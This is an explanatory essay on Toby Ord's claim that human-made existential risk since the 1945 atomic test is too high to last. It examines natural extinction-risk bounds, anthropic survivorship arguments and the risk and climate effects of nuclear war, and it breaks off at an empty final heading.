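# The Precipice: has human-made risk since 1945 been too high to last?

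## What is the claim that humanity has stood at a precipice since 1945?

The Precipice is the philosopher Toby Ord's name for the period that began in July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb. Ord (2020) argued in *The Precipice* that since that test humanity has posed a greater danger to its own future than asteroids, volcanoes and all other natural hazards combined. He also argued that this danger is too high to last, and that within a few centuries people will either reduce it or destroy themselves.

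Ord's central term is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. By potential he means all the futures that people could still bring about. He sorts existential catastrophes by what remains afterwards: no people, people with no civilisation and no way to rebuild one, or a civilisation in a terrible form from which it can never escape. A new dark age would not count if people eventually recovered from it. Ord also thought in 2020 that a nuclear war with North Korea, though terrible, would not pose much threat to humanity's long-term potential, because the country had less than 1 percent as many warheads as Russia or the United States.

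Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe in a stated period. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper. Natural, or background, risk comes from causes independent of human action, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Anthropogenic, or human-made, risk comes from human action and technology. Ord separates the two partly because the evidence for them is so different. Humanity has survived natural hazards for about 2,000 centuries but has lived with nuclear weapons for less than one. Because an existential catastrophe has never happened, nobody can calculate a frequency from past cases.

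Existential risk is usually given as a per-century risk, written *r*, which is the chance of an existential catastrophe in a century given that none has happened before it. The condition is needed because humanity can lose its whole future only once. A per-century risk of 1 in 6 is about 1 in 550 each year if the danger is constant. Such numbers express someone's considered degree of belief, and Ord says that his cannot be precise. He gives them anyway because words are even less precise. One reader may take "a grave risk" to mean 1 percent and another 99 percent.

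### The argument in five steps

Ord makes his case in continuous prose, over a few pages of his first chapter. It comes apart into five steps.

1. Natural existential risk has always been low.
2. With the atomic bomb, human-made risk overtook natural risk.
3. Human-made risk has grown since then, and it is now unsustainable: so high that humanity is unlikely to survive many centuries of it.
4. So, "one way or another", the period of high risk will end within a few centuries.
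5. It will end in safety, because humanity brings the risk down to a sustainable level, or it will end in destruction.

Ord gives a figure for each of the first three steps. In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he said that total natural risk could not be much higher than about 1 in 10,000 per century, a figure he bases chiefly on how long the species has already lasted. His best guess for the twentieth century, in the book, is 1 in 100. Nearly all of that risk must fall in the century's last fifty-five years, since on his account the risk before the first atomic test came from natural hazards. He puts the risk for the present century at 1 in 6, after adding up separate estimates for each danger.

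Ord's twentieth-century estimate of 1 in 100 is a hundred times the natural risk, and his later estimate of 1 in 6 is nearly 1,700 times it. The comparison is a little loose, because the first covers extinction or unrecoverable collapse, while the second covers every kind of existential catastrophe. But the gaps are so wide that this hardly affects the argument.

Human-made risk could exceed the natural risk of 1 in 10,000 per century without making the period short. Ord granted this to Wiblin and colleagues, saying that if the risk were only 1 percent per century, the period could perhaps go on for a very long time. On his own numbers, then, the risk of the twentieth century would not have been enough to support step 4. The conclusion that the period must be brief depends on the increase from 1 in 100 for the twentieth century to 1 in 6, and most of that increase comes from his judgement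 of two technologies that were still emerging when he wrote, biotechnology and artificial intelligence.

Ord, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, attributes the growth in risk to a gap between humanity's power and its wisdom. Technology has rapidly made humanity more powerful, while foresight and the ability to cooperate have improved slowly if at all. If the gap keeps widening, he expects the risk to keep rising each century. The argument does not depend on this forecast, because even if the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, a period of such high risk would be unlikely to last long.

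The figures date from 2020. Almost four years after the book appeared, Ord judged in *The Precipice Revisited* that the existential risk from climate change had gone down and that nuclear risk had gone up. He described changes in both directions for pandemics and AI.

Ord is less pessimistic than this may suggest. He denies that extinction is the inevitable result of scientific progress, or even the most likely one. He also doesn't ask humanity to give up technology, because without it the natural risks, though small in any one century, would add up and eventually cause human extinction.

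The Precipice is easy to confuse with the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch of profound human effects on the environment, because both might officially begin with the first atomic test. Ord notes that this date would mainly be a convenience for the Anthropocene, whereas for the Precipice it marks the arrival of weapons that might end humanity. Geological epochs also typically last millions of years, but Ord expects the Precipice, a period of human history like the Enlightenment or the Industrial Revolution, to end within a few centuries.

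### How confident Ord is

"I think that we are likely to make it through this period," Ord writes. His reason is that people cause the greatest risks and can therefore address them. At a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have a 58 percent chance of surviving three centuries and a 48 percent chance of surviving four. Anyone who accepts the 1 in 6 figure and still thinks survival is likely must therefore expect the risk to fall fairly soon, as Ord does.

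In another interview in 2020, he put the chance that humanity is now living at the "hinge of history", its pivotal period, at about three in four, and said he was not completely sure that his account was even roughly right.

Three in four is still a bold number, given how many centuries there might be. Ord's colleague William MacAskill had argued that if humanity could last a million centuries, the chance that this one is the most important starts at about one in a million, and fuzzy evidence about the present may not raise it much. Ord replied, in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, that some events, including extinction, can happen only once. If one happens early, it can't happen later, so the starting odds should favour early centuries. About 5 percent of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, and by this reasoning he arrived at starting odds of close to 1 in 20.

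If the 1 in 20 and the three in four concern roughly the same claim, the evidence about present dangers still has to multiply the odds by nearly sixty to get from one to the other. Ord also admitted that his method has a weakness, because when he applied it to the past, it gave the strange result that the decisive moment had almost certainly already passed, which he does not believe.

### The Precipice and the time of perils

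The phrase "time of perils" comes from Sagan, who in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) imagined civilisations on many worlds gaining the power to destroy themselves, with some surviving the danger and others perishing. Ord uses the passage as the epigraph to his first chapter. Philosophers have since used the phrase for a more exact claim. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad uses "time of perils hypothesis" for the forecast that humanity faces a few more centuries of high existential risk and that, if it survives them, the risk will fall to a low level. Arguments that rely on the hypothesis also need the risk to stay low for a very long time.

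The time of perils hypothesis goes further than Ord's argument. The five steps of that argument lead to the conclusion that either the risk will fall or catastrophe will come. The hypothesis adds that, for survivors, the risk will fall a long way and stay low. If the risk instead stayed at 1 in 6 per century forever, Ord's conclusion would still be right, because the period would very probably be short and would end in destruction, but the time of perils hypothesis would be false. Humanity would have about a 16 percent chance of lasting ten centuries, and anyone alive at the end of them would face the same 1 in 6 risk in the eleventh.

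Much depends on the added claim that a safer time will follow, as a calculation in *High risk, low reward* shows. Thorstad assumes a risk of 20 percent per century to illustrate what he calls existential risk pessimism, the view that existential risk this century is very high. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 percent to 18, gives a 2 percent chance of averting a catastrophe. If one more dangerous century follows, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving it, so the cut adds 1.6 percentage points to the chance of reaching the safer time beyond.

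The value of those 1.6 points depends on how safe the later period is. If the later risk is 1 in 1,000 per century, humanity could expect about a thousand further centuries, and if every century is equally valuable, the action is worth about sixteen centuries of human life. If the later risk is 1 in 100, it is worth 1.6 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries instead of two, the action is worth only about a tenth of a century in either case. So someone could accept all five of Ord's steps and still not know whether reducing the risk today is enormously or only moderately valuable, because the steps don't specify how far the risk would fall or how long it would stay low.

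Thorstad sees a further difficulty. People think the risk is high today because they have built technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Someone who accepts step 3 therefore needs separate reasons to expect it to fall. Ord offers some, such as how quickly concern for the environment became part of ordinary morality. But he told Wiblin and colleagues that the main case in his book concerns the present level of risk, and not necessarily the chance of reaching what he calls existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low.

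### Which steps are empirical

Step 1 is that natural risk has been low throughout our species' history, and step 2 is that human-made risk overtook it with the atomic bomb. Both are empirical claims, so new evidence could overturn either.

Step 3 combines judgement and arithmetic. Ord uses his judgement to answer two empirical questions, how large human-made risk is now and whether it has grown. Whether a risk of that size is too high to last is arithmetic, and so is the "few centuries" of step 4.

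Step 5 is close to pure logic, because if a period of high risk ends, either the risk has fallen or the catastrophe has happened. But it does not follow that a risk that has fallen will stay down, so calling that ending "safety" again requires evidence.

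## How large is the natural risk, and how is it known?

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the total natural risk could have been, given that the species is still here. There are no past human extinctions to count, and adding up the estimated risk of extinction from each known natural hazard would leave out any hazard that nobody has thought of. Reasoning from the species' survival is the main basis for Ord's estimate that the natural risk is 1 in 10,000 per century.

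### What a survival record rules out

Suppose humanity has the same small chance *m* of dying out from natural causes every year. The chance of surviving one year is then 1 − *m*, and the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *m*)^*T*, which is very nearly exp(−*mT*) for small *m*.

Modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 200,000 years old. If the yearly natural extinction risk *m* were 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting that long would be exp(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. It is more reasonable to reject so high a risk than to believe humanity was that lucky.

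There is no single right threshold for how improbable survival must be before a rate is rejected, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use several. They compare each rate with a baseline of 1 in 100 million per year, at which 200,000 years of survival would be almost certain. Their looser test rejects any rate that makes survival less than a tenth as probable as the baseline does. Setting exp(−*mT*) equal to 0.1 gives *mT* = 2.3, so *m* is about 1 in 87,000 per year. Their strictest test replaces the tenth with a millionth, which gives *mT* = 13.8 and a yearly risk of about 1 in 14,000. They conclude that the true rate is likely to be below the first bound and almost guaranteed to be below the second.

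A longer record gives a lower ceiling. For the two million years of the genus *Homo*, the same two calculations give 1 in 870,000 and 1 in 140,000 per year. Multiplying the yearly risks by a hundred gives the ceilings per century:

| Survival record | Likely ceiling, per century | Almost guaranteed ceiling, per century |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans, Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 870 | 1 in 145 |
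| 315,000 years (modern humans, Moroccan fossil) | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 230 |
| 588,000 years (split from the Neanderthals) | 1 in 2,550 | 1 in 430 |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 1,450 |

Ord's 1 in 10,000 is below every ceiling in the table, but only the ceiling from the genus record is close to it. The record of *Homo sapiens* alone barely distinguishes 1 in 10,000 from, say, 1 in 2,000. Humanity would have had an 82 percent chance of lasting 200,000 years at the first rate and a 37 percent chance at the second, so its survival would not be surprising at either rate.

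The method can set an upper limit only on risks that have stayed constant or fallen since the record began, so it cannot be used for the risk from nuclear weapons, for example.

### Other species

Other branches of the genus died out during the two-million-year record, so measuring only the branch that lasted makes the past look safer than it was. The lifetimes of many species are a useful check on this bias.

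Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report a median lifetime of about 620,000 years for hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives), or 970,000 years after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. A typical lifetime of about a million years means an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century, which is Ord's estimate. Some of those species probably died out because of competition from our ancestors, so the purely natural rate may have been a little lower.

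The highest cited fossil estimate for mammals in general is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or about a 1 in 5,600 chance per century for each species. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, a 2020 study of vertebrate losses, uses almost the same background rate, 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century. Other estimates for mammals are several times lower. Humans are numerous, eat almost anything and live almost everywhere, which should reduce their risk relative to the typical mammal, but their large bodies and long generations should increase it.

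Mass extinctions happen at a much lower rate than any of these. The fossil record of the past 541 million years contains five major ones and thirteen smaller ones, an average of one every 30 million years.

### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

*NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of near-Earth asteroids that draws on telescope surveys, estimates that asteroids wider than 1 km hit Earth about once every 640,000 years, and those wider than 5 km about once every 33 million years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used older estimates of 500,000 and 6 million years, so impacts by asteroids wider than 5 km are about five times rarer in the newer model.

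Smaller asteroids hit Earth far more often. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) simulated five million objects wider than about 140 metres over 150 years. Three hit Earth, from which they estimated one impact every 11,000 years. Three hits are too few for a precise estimate, and *NEOMOD 3* gives an interval of about 20,000 years. An asteroid of this size might fall in the ocean and kill nobody.

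The extinction risk from asteroid impacts depends on how large an asteroid must be to kill everyone. To threaten the whole species, an impact would have to throw up enough dust and sulphur to disrupt photosynthesis around the world, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take 5 km as a rough threshold. With that threshold, the risk is at most 1 in 330,000 per century. If 1 km were enough, the risk would be 1 in 6,400 per century, more than Ord allows for all natural hazards together, but 1 km is probably far too small.

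Present risk may be lower than these long-run averages, because astronomers can now search for dangerous asteroids. No asteroid discovered so far has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth, according to Nugent and colleagues. They also argue that a spacecraft could deflect an asteroid about 150 metres wide, given years or decades of warning. NASA's DART mission has already nudged one of that size. An object 5 km wide would be much harder to deflect.

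Supervolcanoes are less well understood. Estimates of how often an eruption throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material range from once in 1.1 million years, in a 2004 study, to once in 17,000 years, in a 2018 one. The 2018 rate is slightly below Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' strictest ceiling of 1 in 14,000 per year, although they describe it as higher. It is about five times their looser ceiling of 1 in 87,000.

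This is consistent with the bound, since most such eruptions evidently leave survivors. If the 2018 rate is right, people have lived through about a dozen of them in 200,000 years. If each had carried even a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all twelve would have been about 7 percent.

The largest eruption of the past two million years, Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago. There is only weak evidence that it nearly wiped out humanity, as some researchers think. Human communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most other great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time. The volcanic events that geologists link to mass extinctions are flood basalts, enormous outpourings of lava that occur once every 20 to 30 million years.

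The known natural hazards that could plausibly kill everyone therefore pose a combined risk of about 1 in 130,000 per century, assuming that every such event would cause human extinction. This total covers 5 km asteroids, flood basalts, gamma-ray bursts, nearby supernovae and a hypothetical collapse of the vacuum of space, and it uses the frequencies in the 2019 paper with the newer asteroid figure. Ord's figure is more than ten times that total, which leaves room for disease, climate shifts, rival species and hazards that nobody has identified.

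### Does survivorship bias spoil the bound?

If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to record it, so people who study their own past will always find that humanity survived, whatever the true risk was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their result. They assumed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language, writing or science, before they could study their own record. They then considered only histories in which humans passed that step before dying out.

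If the step is a single chance event, the distortion stays small however rare the event is. The looser ceiling rises from 1 in 87,000 per year to about 1 in 53,000 at most, and the stricter one from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. The distortion is small because, under a high extinction risk, the few species that develop science must do so quickly. If species typically died out after 1,000 years, the survivors would have a history of about 1,000 years, far shorter than the 200,000 years of human history.

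The bound fails in this test only if science takes close to 200,000 years to develop and almost never arrives sooner. Every observer would then see a long past, even if the natural risk were high. The paper considers such rigid timing implausible, because some African communities were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

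*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) had already raised a stronger form of the worry. In its simplest model, a catastrophe has probability *P* in a given period, and humanity survives it with probability *Q*. For people alive afterwards, the probability that it happened is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). With *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, this is 1 in 11. The true probability is 5.5 times as high, so survivors who trust their own history will badly underestimate the danger. As *Q* approaches zero, the error grows without limit. The paper concludes that history deserves "no confidence" as a guide to events that would certainly kill everyone.

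Even if they are right, the problem is worst for hazards that scientists know mainly from Earth's own rocks, especially supervolcanoes. It has little effect on the asteroid frequencies above, which come from observing the asteroids themselves. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) avoided the problem for catastrophes that would destroy the whole planet by using the ages of planets and Earth's relatively late formation. It found that such events happen at most once in a billion years.

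Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the 5.5 but denies that it should change anyone's estimate. To see why, suppose the record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, which humanity survived. The chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11, and each eruption has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, as in the 2010 paper.

Given that humanity survived, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times more probable under the high rate than under the low one, which is the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues. But survival through all eleven periods is also evidence, and it is about 280 times more probable under the low rate. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the low rate by about 72 to 1. Counting one eruption in eleven periods and ignoring the survivorship problem gives exactly the same answer.

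Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies Earth's history. Her existence never depended on Earth escaping a fatal eruption, so she can estimate the eruption rate in the usual way. Thomas argues that Jack, who lives on Earth and has the same records, has no reason to read them differently just because he could never have discovered a fatal eruption in his past.

He then applies the point to the 2019 paper. Its correction for survivorship assumed that humans would become observers before dying out, but the fact that they did is itself a sign of low risk. The chance that humanity has lasted 200,000 years and become an observer within that time is exp(−*mT*) multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on *m*. The factor cancels when two rates are compared, so the original ceilings still hold even if science does need a fixed 200,000 years.

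Thomas concedes that his argument relies on a contested view of how people should reason from the fact of their own existence. The remaining dispute looks minor, though. In the comments under a post by Rose (2024), also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Lukas Finnveden gave an example with two planets and an even chance that the risk is high. Under the two main rival rules for such reasoning, the chance of high risk fell to 38.5 percent and 35.7 percent after one period of survival, whereas it would have stayed at 50 percent if survival were no evidence.

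### Collapse without extinction

Everything so far concerns extinction. We can learn almost nothing from the forager record about the risk of an unrecoverable collapse, because foragers had no industrial civilisation to lose.

The same method gives only weak limits on the risk of permanent collapse, because the relevant records are short. Farming is about 10,000 years old, so the looser test rules out a risk above about 1 in 43 per century. Industrial society is about 250 years old, so its survival rules out almost nothing.

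The frequencies of the hazards are more helpful. At one supereruption every 17,000 years, the chance of one in a given century is 1 in 170. If one in ten supereruptions would bring down civilisation everywhere, and one in ten of those collapses would be permanent, the risk of permanent collapse would be 1 in 17,000 per century. That is more than half of Ord's total for all natural risks. If both chances were one in three, the risk would be about 1 in 1,500. We can't tell from past eruptions which guess is closer, because none of this size has struck an industrial society.

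Collapse is easier to cause than extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that extinction would require the death of virtually everyone across a very wide range of environments. But a collapse would be permanent only if the survivors and all their descendants failed to rebuild. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, which is some reason to think that people could start again.

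Modern conditions can also make a natural event worse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention a small asteroid strike that a government mistakes for a nuclear attack, and a disease that spreads around the world by air travel. They argue that most of the added danger in such cases is human-made. For natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under their most optimistic upper bound on that risk.

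### If the natural risk were ten times higher

The possibility of collapse makes it hard to rule out a natural risk of 1 in 1,000 per century. Ord's estimate for the twentieth century would then be only ten times the natural risk, and his estimate of 1 in 6 for this century about 170 times. Human-made risk would still be much larger, and the expected length of the dangerous period would hardly change, because 1 in 1,000 adds almost nothing to 1 in 6.

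Natural risk would have to be 1 in 100 per century to equal Ord's figure for the twentieth century. The survival of *Homo sapiens* almost rules out a natural extinction risk that high, since even the most cautious upper bound is 1 in 145 per century. The risk of collapse from the two best-studied natural hazards is also lower than 1 in 100. If every supereruption and every 1 km asteroid impact caused a permanent collapse, the combined risk would be about 1 in 165 per century.

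The estimate of human-made risk is the less certain part of the comparison. If Ord's 1 in 100 for the twentieth century is ten times too high, and the natural risk is ten times higher than he thinks, the two risks are equal.

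## Did nuclear weapons raise human-made risk above the natural level?

Ord's choice to date the Precipice from July 1945 is a claim about nuclear weapons, since no other technology of the 1940s could plausibly have ended humanity. Nuclear existential risk is the chance of a large nuclear war multiplied by the chance that such a war would be an existential catastrophe. This risk can be small and still exceed the natural risk. If a large war has a 10 percent chance of happening in a century, and 1 in 1,000 such wars would permanently destroy humanity's potential, the nuclear risk is 1 in 10,000 per century, the same as Ord's estimate of the natural risk.

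### The Cuban Missile Crisis and other close calls

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union was installing in Cuba. President Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October. Two days later the United States began a naval blockade and put its nuclear forces at DEFCON 2, one step short of nuclear war. Kennedy had agreed to attack Cuba at once if anyone shot down a U-2 spy plane. On 27 October a Soviet general shot one down, against the orders of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kennedy called off the attack and sent a secret ultimatum instead. Khrushchev doubted that he could stop his forces from shooting down another plane, and the next day he announced that he would remove the missiles.

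According to Ord, the danger was greater than either leader understood. Cuba held 158 nuclear warheads, more than 90 of them tactical weapons for destroying an invasion fleet, but American officials assumed that the Soviets would answer a conventional attack on the island with conventional weapons. Khrushchev at first let the local commander decide whether to use the tactical weapons. He withdrew that permission after Kennedy's announcement but came to fear that his troops would disobey.

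On the same Saturday, an American warship dropped depth charges as warning shots near B-59, a Soviet submarine armed with a nuclear torpedo. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, had lost radio contact and thought war might already have started. He ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the other three submarines, the agreement of those two officers would have been enough to launch. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused. The story comes largely from the later recollection of one officer aboard, and Ord acknowledges that Savitsky might not have gone through with the launch.

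People close to the crisis disagreed widely about how likely nuclear war had been. Kennedy told an adviser soon afterwards that the chance was between one in three and even. Paul Nitze, who advised Kennedy's war council, put it at 10 percent the day after the crisis ended. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in *Danger and Survival* (1988) that it might have been as large as 1 in 100. None of the three knew about the tactical warheads when he gave his figure. Ord thinks Kennedy and Nitze were somewhat too pessimistic given what they knew, but that the later revelations roughly justify their numbers. His own estimate is between 10 and 50 percent.

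The lower half of that range is easier to defend. For the crisis to become a full-scale war by the route that worries Ord most, the United States had to attack Cuba, Soviet troops had to respond with nuclear weapons, and the fighting had to spread to the two countries' homelands. If these steps had chances of 40, 50 and 60 percent, the chance of all three was 12 percent. Reaching 50 percent by this route would require chances of about 70, 85 and 85 percent. Other routes, such as a torpedo from B-59, add to the total, but each also needed several things to go wrong.

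Most other close calls were false alarms. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because they were running data from a training exercise. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. In January 1995 Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the case used to authorise a nuclear launch. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report from the British policy institute Chatham House, lists thirteen cases between 1962 and 2002 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used.

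The thirteen near misses might show that one more mistake could have led to war each time, or that the safeguards worked each time. Petrov's job, for example, was to pass on warnings, and his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch. But even if each case had only a 1 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance that at least one would have done so was about 12 percent.

### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

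Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The reasoning that sets an upper limit on natural risk from humanity's survival also applies to nuclear war, but 81 years is a very short record. If the yearly chance of nuclear war, now called *m*, were constant, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be (1 − *m*)^81.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in a century |
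|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 92 percent | 10 percent |
| 1 percent | 44 percent | 63 percent |
| 2 percent | 19 percent | 87 percent |

The 81 years without a nuclear war since 1945 make a yearly chance of 2 percent somewhat unlikely, but they hardly help distinguish 1 percent from 0.1 percent. The yearly chance would have to exceed 2.8 percent for the probability of going 81 years without a nuclear war to fall below one in ten. Survivorship bias matters less here than it does for extinction, because most nuclear wars would leave people alive to record them.

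Ord's estimate for Cuba is more informative than the record alone. A single 10 percent risk spread over 81 years averages 0.13 percent a year, and a single 50 percent risk averages 0.86 percent. If he is right about that one week, the average yearly risk since 1945 has been at least 0.13 percent, even if every other week carried no risk. The risk may not be the same now, because nothing quite like the 1962 crisis has happened since.

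The other estimates come from forecasts. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys. The median answer was 5 percent among experts, 1 percent among superforecasters and 10 percent in a sample of the American public. Over about 21 years, these answers work out to yearly rates of 0.24, 0.05 and 0.5 percent. If the rates stayed constant, the chance per century would be about 22 percent by the experts' figure and about 5 percent by the superforecasters'.

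The experts thought the danger was spread fairly evenly over five rivalries, with Russia and NATO slightly ahead of China and the United States, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. The mix matters for existential risk because a war between India and Pakistan could easily kill 10 million people without threatening humanity's long-term potential. If Russia and NATO account for a quarter of the experts' 5 percent, the chance of a war between them, the most dangerous kind, is a little over 1 percent by 2045, or about 6 percent per century.

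The forecasts also depended on events. The median participant thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 a 25 percent chance and thought it would roughly double the risk. A constant rate is therefore a simplification that averages calm years with a few much more dangerous weeks.

Earlier groups of experts gave higher yearly rates, though they were answering different questions. According to Williams and colleagues, eleven experts in 1997 gave a median estimate of a 29 percent chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within fifty years, or about 0.7 percent a year. In 2005 a survey for Senator Richard Lugar found a median estimate of 20 percent for a nuclear attack of any kind within ten years. No such attack occurred in that time, but this is only weak evidence against a 20 percent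 forecast.

Scouras (2019) writes in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and "span the spectrum from zero to certainty". This describes the literature fairly, but the evidence supports a narrower range. The long peace makes rates of several percent a year improbable, and the close calls make rates below 1 in 10,000 a year hard to believe.

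### Would a nuclear war be an existential catastrophe?

Ord warns against treating the chance of nuclear war as the chance that humanity ends. He puts the total existential risk for the twentieth century at 1 percent. If the Cuban missile crisis had a 10 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, then such a war can have had at most a 10 percent chance of being an existential catastrophe, because 10 percent of 10 percent is 1 percent. If the crisis had a 50 percent chance of ending in war, the limit falls to 2 percent.

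These limits are generous because they leave none of the century's risk for 1979, 1983 or any other danger. Ord's estimates therefore imply that humanity would most probably have recovered from a nuclear war in 1962. Bundy's estimate of 1 in 100 implies no such limit, because even if a war were certain to end humanity, the risk would not exceed the 1 percent.

Blast and fire alone could not kill everyone, so the answer depends on what would happen to people far from the targets. Scientists in the early Cold War worried about radioactive fallout and damage to the ozone layer. Since the 1980s the main concern has been nuclear winter. In this scenario, burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out. The soot blocks sunlight for years, the surface cools, and harvests fail around the world.

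Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, estimated how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They used a climate model to simulate the weather under six amounts of stratospheric soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. They then used crop and fishery models to work out the food left in each country in the second year after the war, assuming that international trade had stopped. If India and Pakistan used a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs, producing 5 million tonnes of soot, about 255 million people would starve. If 500 larger weapons produced 47 million tonnes, about 2.5 billion would starve. More than 5 billion would starve after a war between the United States and Russia with 4,400 warheads and 150 million tonnes of soot.

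The amounts of soot were inputs to this study, and researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, dispute them. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated the fires for the same hundred-bomb war between India and Pakistan. They modelled the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke over one city area, then scaled up the result. The fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far short of the usual 5 million, but the great majority of it never rose above the weather, and the cooling was much smaller. When the team placed 5 million tonnes directly in the upper atmosphere, the cooling was similar to that in earlier studies.

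The disagreement is therefore mostly about fires rather than climate. Robock and other critics replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with too little fuel for a firestorm like Hiroshima's. In a 2020 study, Wagman and colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory varied the amount of fuel. With 1 gram of burned fuel per square centimetre, the smoke soon left the atmosphere and had no global effect. With 16 grams, soot from a hundred such fires reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth.

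The US Congress asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to review the environmental effects of nuclear war. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), contains no new modelling, and fallout was outside its remit. It describes the path from explosion to famine as a series of steps, with uncertainty accumulating at each one, and counts fires and their emissions among the least understood. It is not well known how much fuel a modern city holds, how rubble burns, or how much soot rain would remove before it reached the stratosphere. The report concludes that nobody can yet precisely estimate the environmental or social outcome of any particular nuclear war. Scientists still disagree about whether urban fires would lift enough soot to alter the climate (Arms Control Association, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*).

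The committee said that the wars now plausible are much smaller than those in the 1980s studies, some of which assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the 4,400 used in the estimate of 5 billion deaths. It assumed that each side would fire only half its stockpile and keep the rest to deter other countries. But cooling may not fall in proportion to the number of warheads, because once smoke is thick enough, more of it blocks little extra light.

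Even the 5 billion deaths would fall far short of extinction, since about a billion people would remain. In the famine model, Australia and New Zealand could still feed themselves, though large numbers of refugees would probably arrive. In his 2024 update, Ord said there is no known scientific pathway from all-out nuclear war with current arsenals to human extinction. He also said there is no "solid story" of how such a war could permanently end civilisation, and gave this as one reason why his estimate in the book was not higher. Scouras goes further and calls it careless to describe nuclear war as an existential risk.

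If extinction is so unlikely, most of the existential risk must come from permanent collapse. Unlike the first farmers, survivors would start with books, domesticated crops and plenty of refined metal in ruined cities. William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that civilisation would very probably recover even if a catastrophe killed 99 percent of people. But he worried that a second industrial revolution might be harder than the first, because people have already burned much of the easily reached coal that the first industrial countries relied on.

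Other paths from nuclear war to existential catastrophe are more speculative. Survivors might fight a second nuclear war with the remaining weapons, or a new disease might reach them while they were few and hungry. They might also recover under a permanent tyranny, which counts as an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. Each of these is unlikely, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate their probabilities carefully.

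In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, Karger and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams and colleagues report that the median nuclear expert said 8 percent and the median superforecaster 4 percent. For nuclear extinction, which included any fall in population below 5,000, the medians were about 0.55 and 0.07 percent. Dividing the second pair of figures by the first suggests that the experts thought a catastrophe that large had roughly a 7 percent chance of wiping out humanity, and the superforecasters about 2 percent. Ratios of medians are only rough, but these fall in the same range as the limits implied by Ord's account of 1962.

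These estimates look high for extinction alone. No published model of nuclear winter predicts that everyone would die, so 7 percent is a high probability to assign to mechanisms that nobody has described. The estimates are easier to accept if they cover both extinction and permanent collapse, and something nearer 1 percent seems at least as reasonable.

### Is 1945 the right date?

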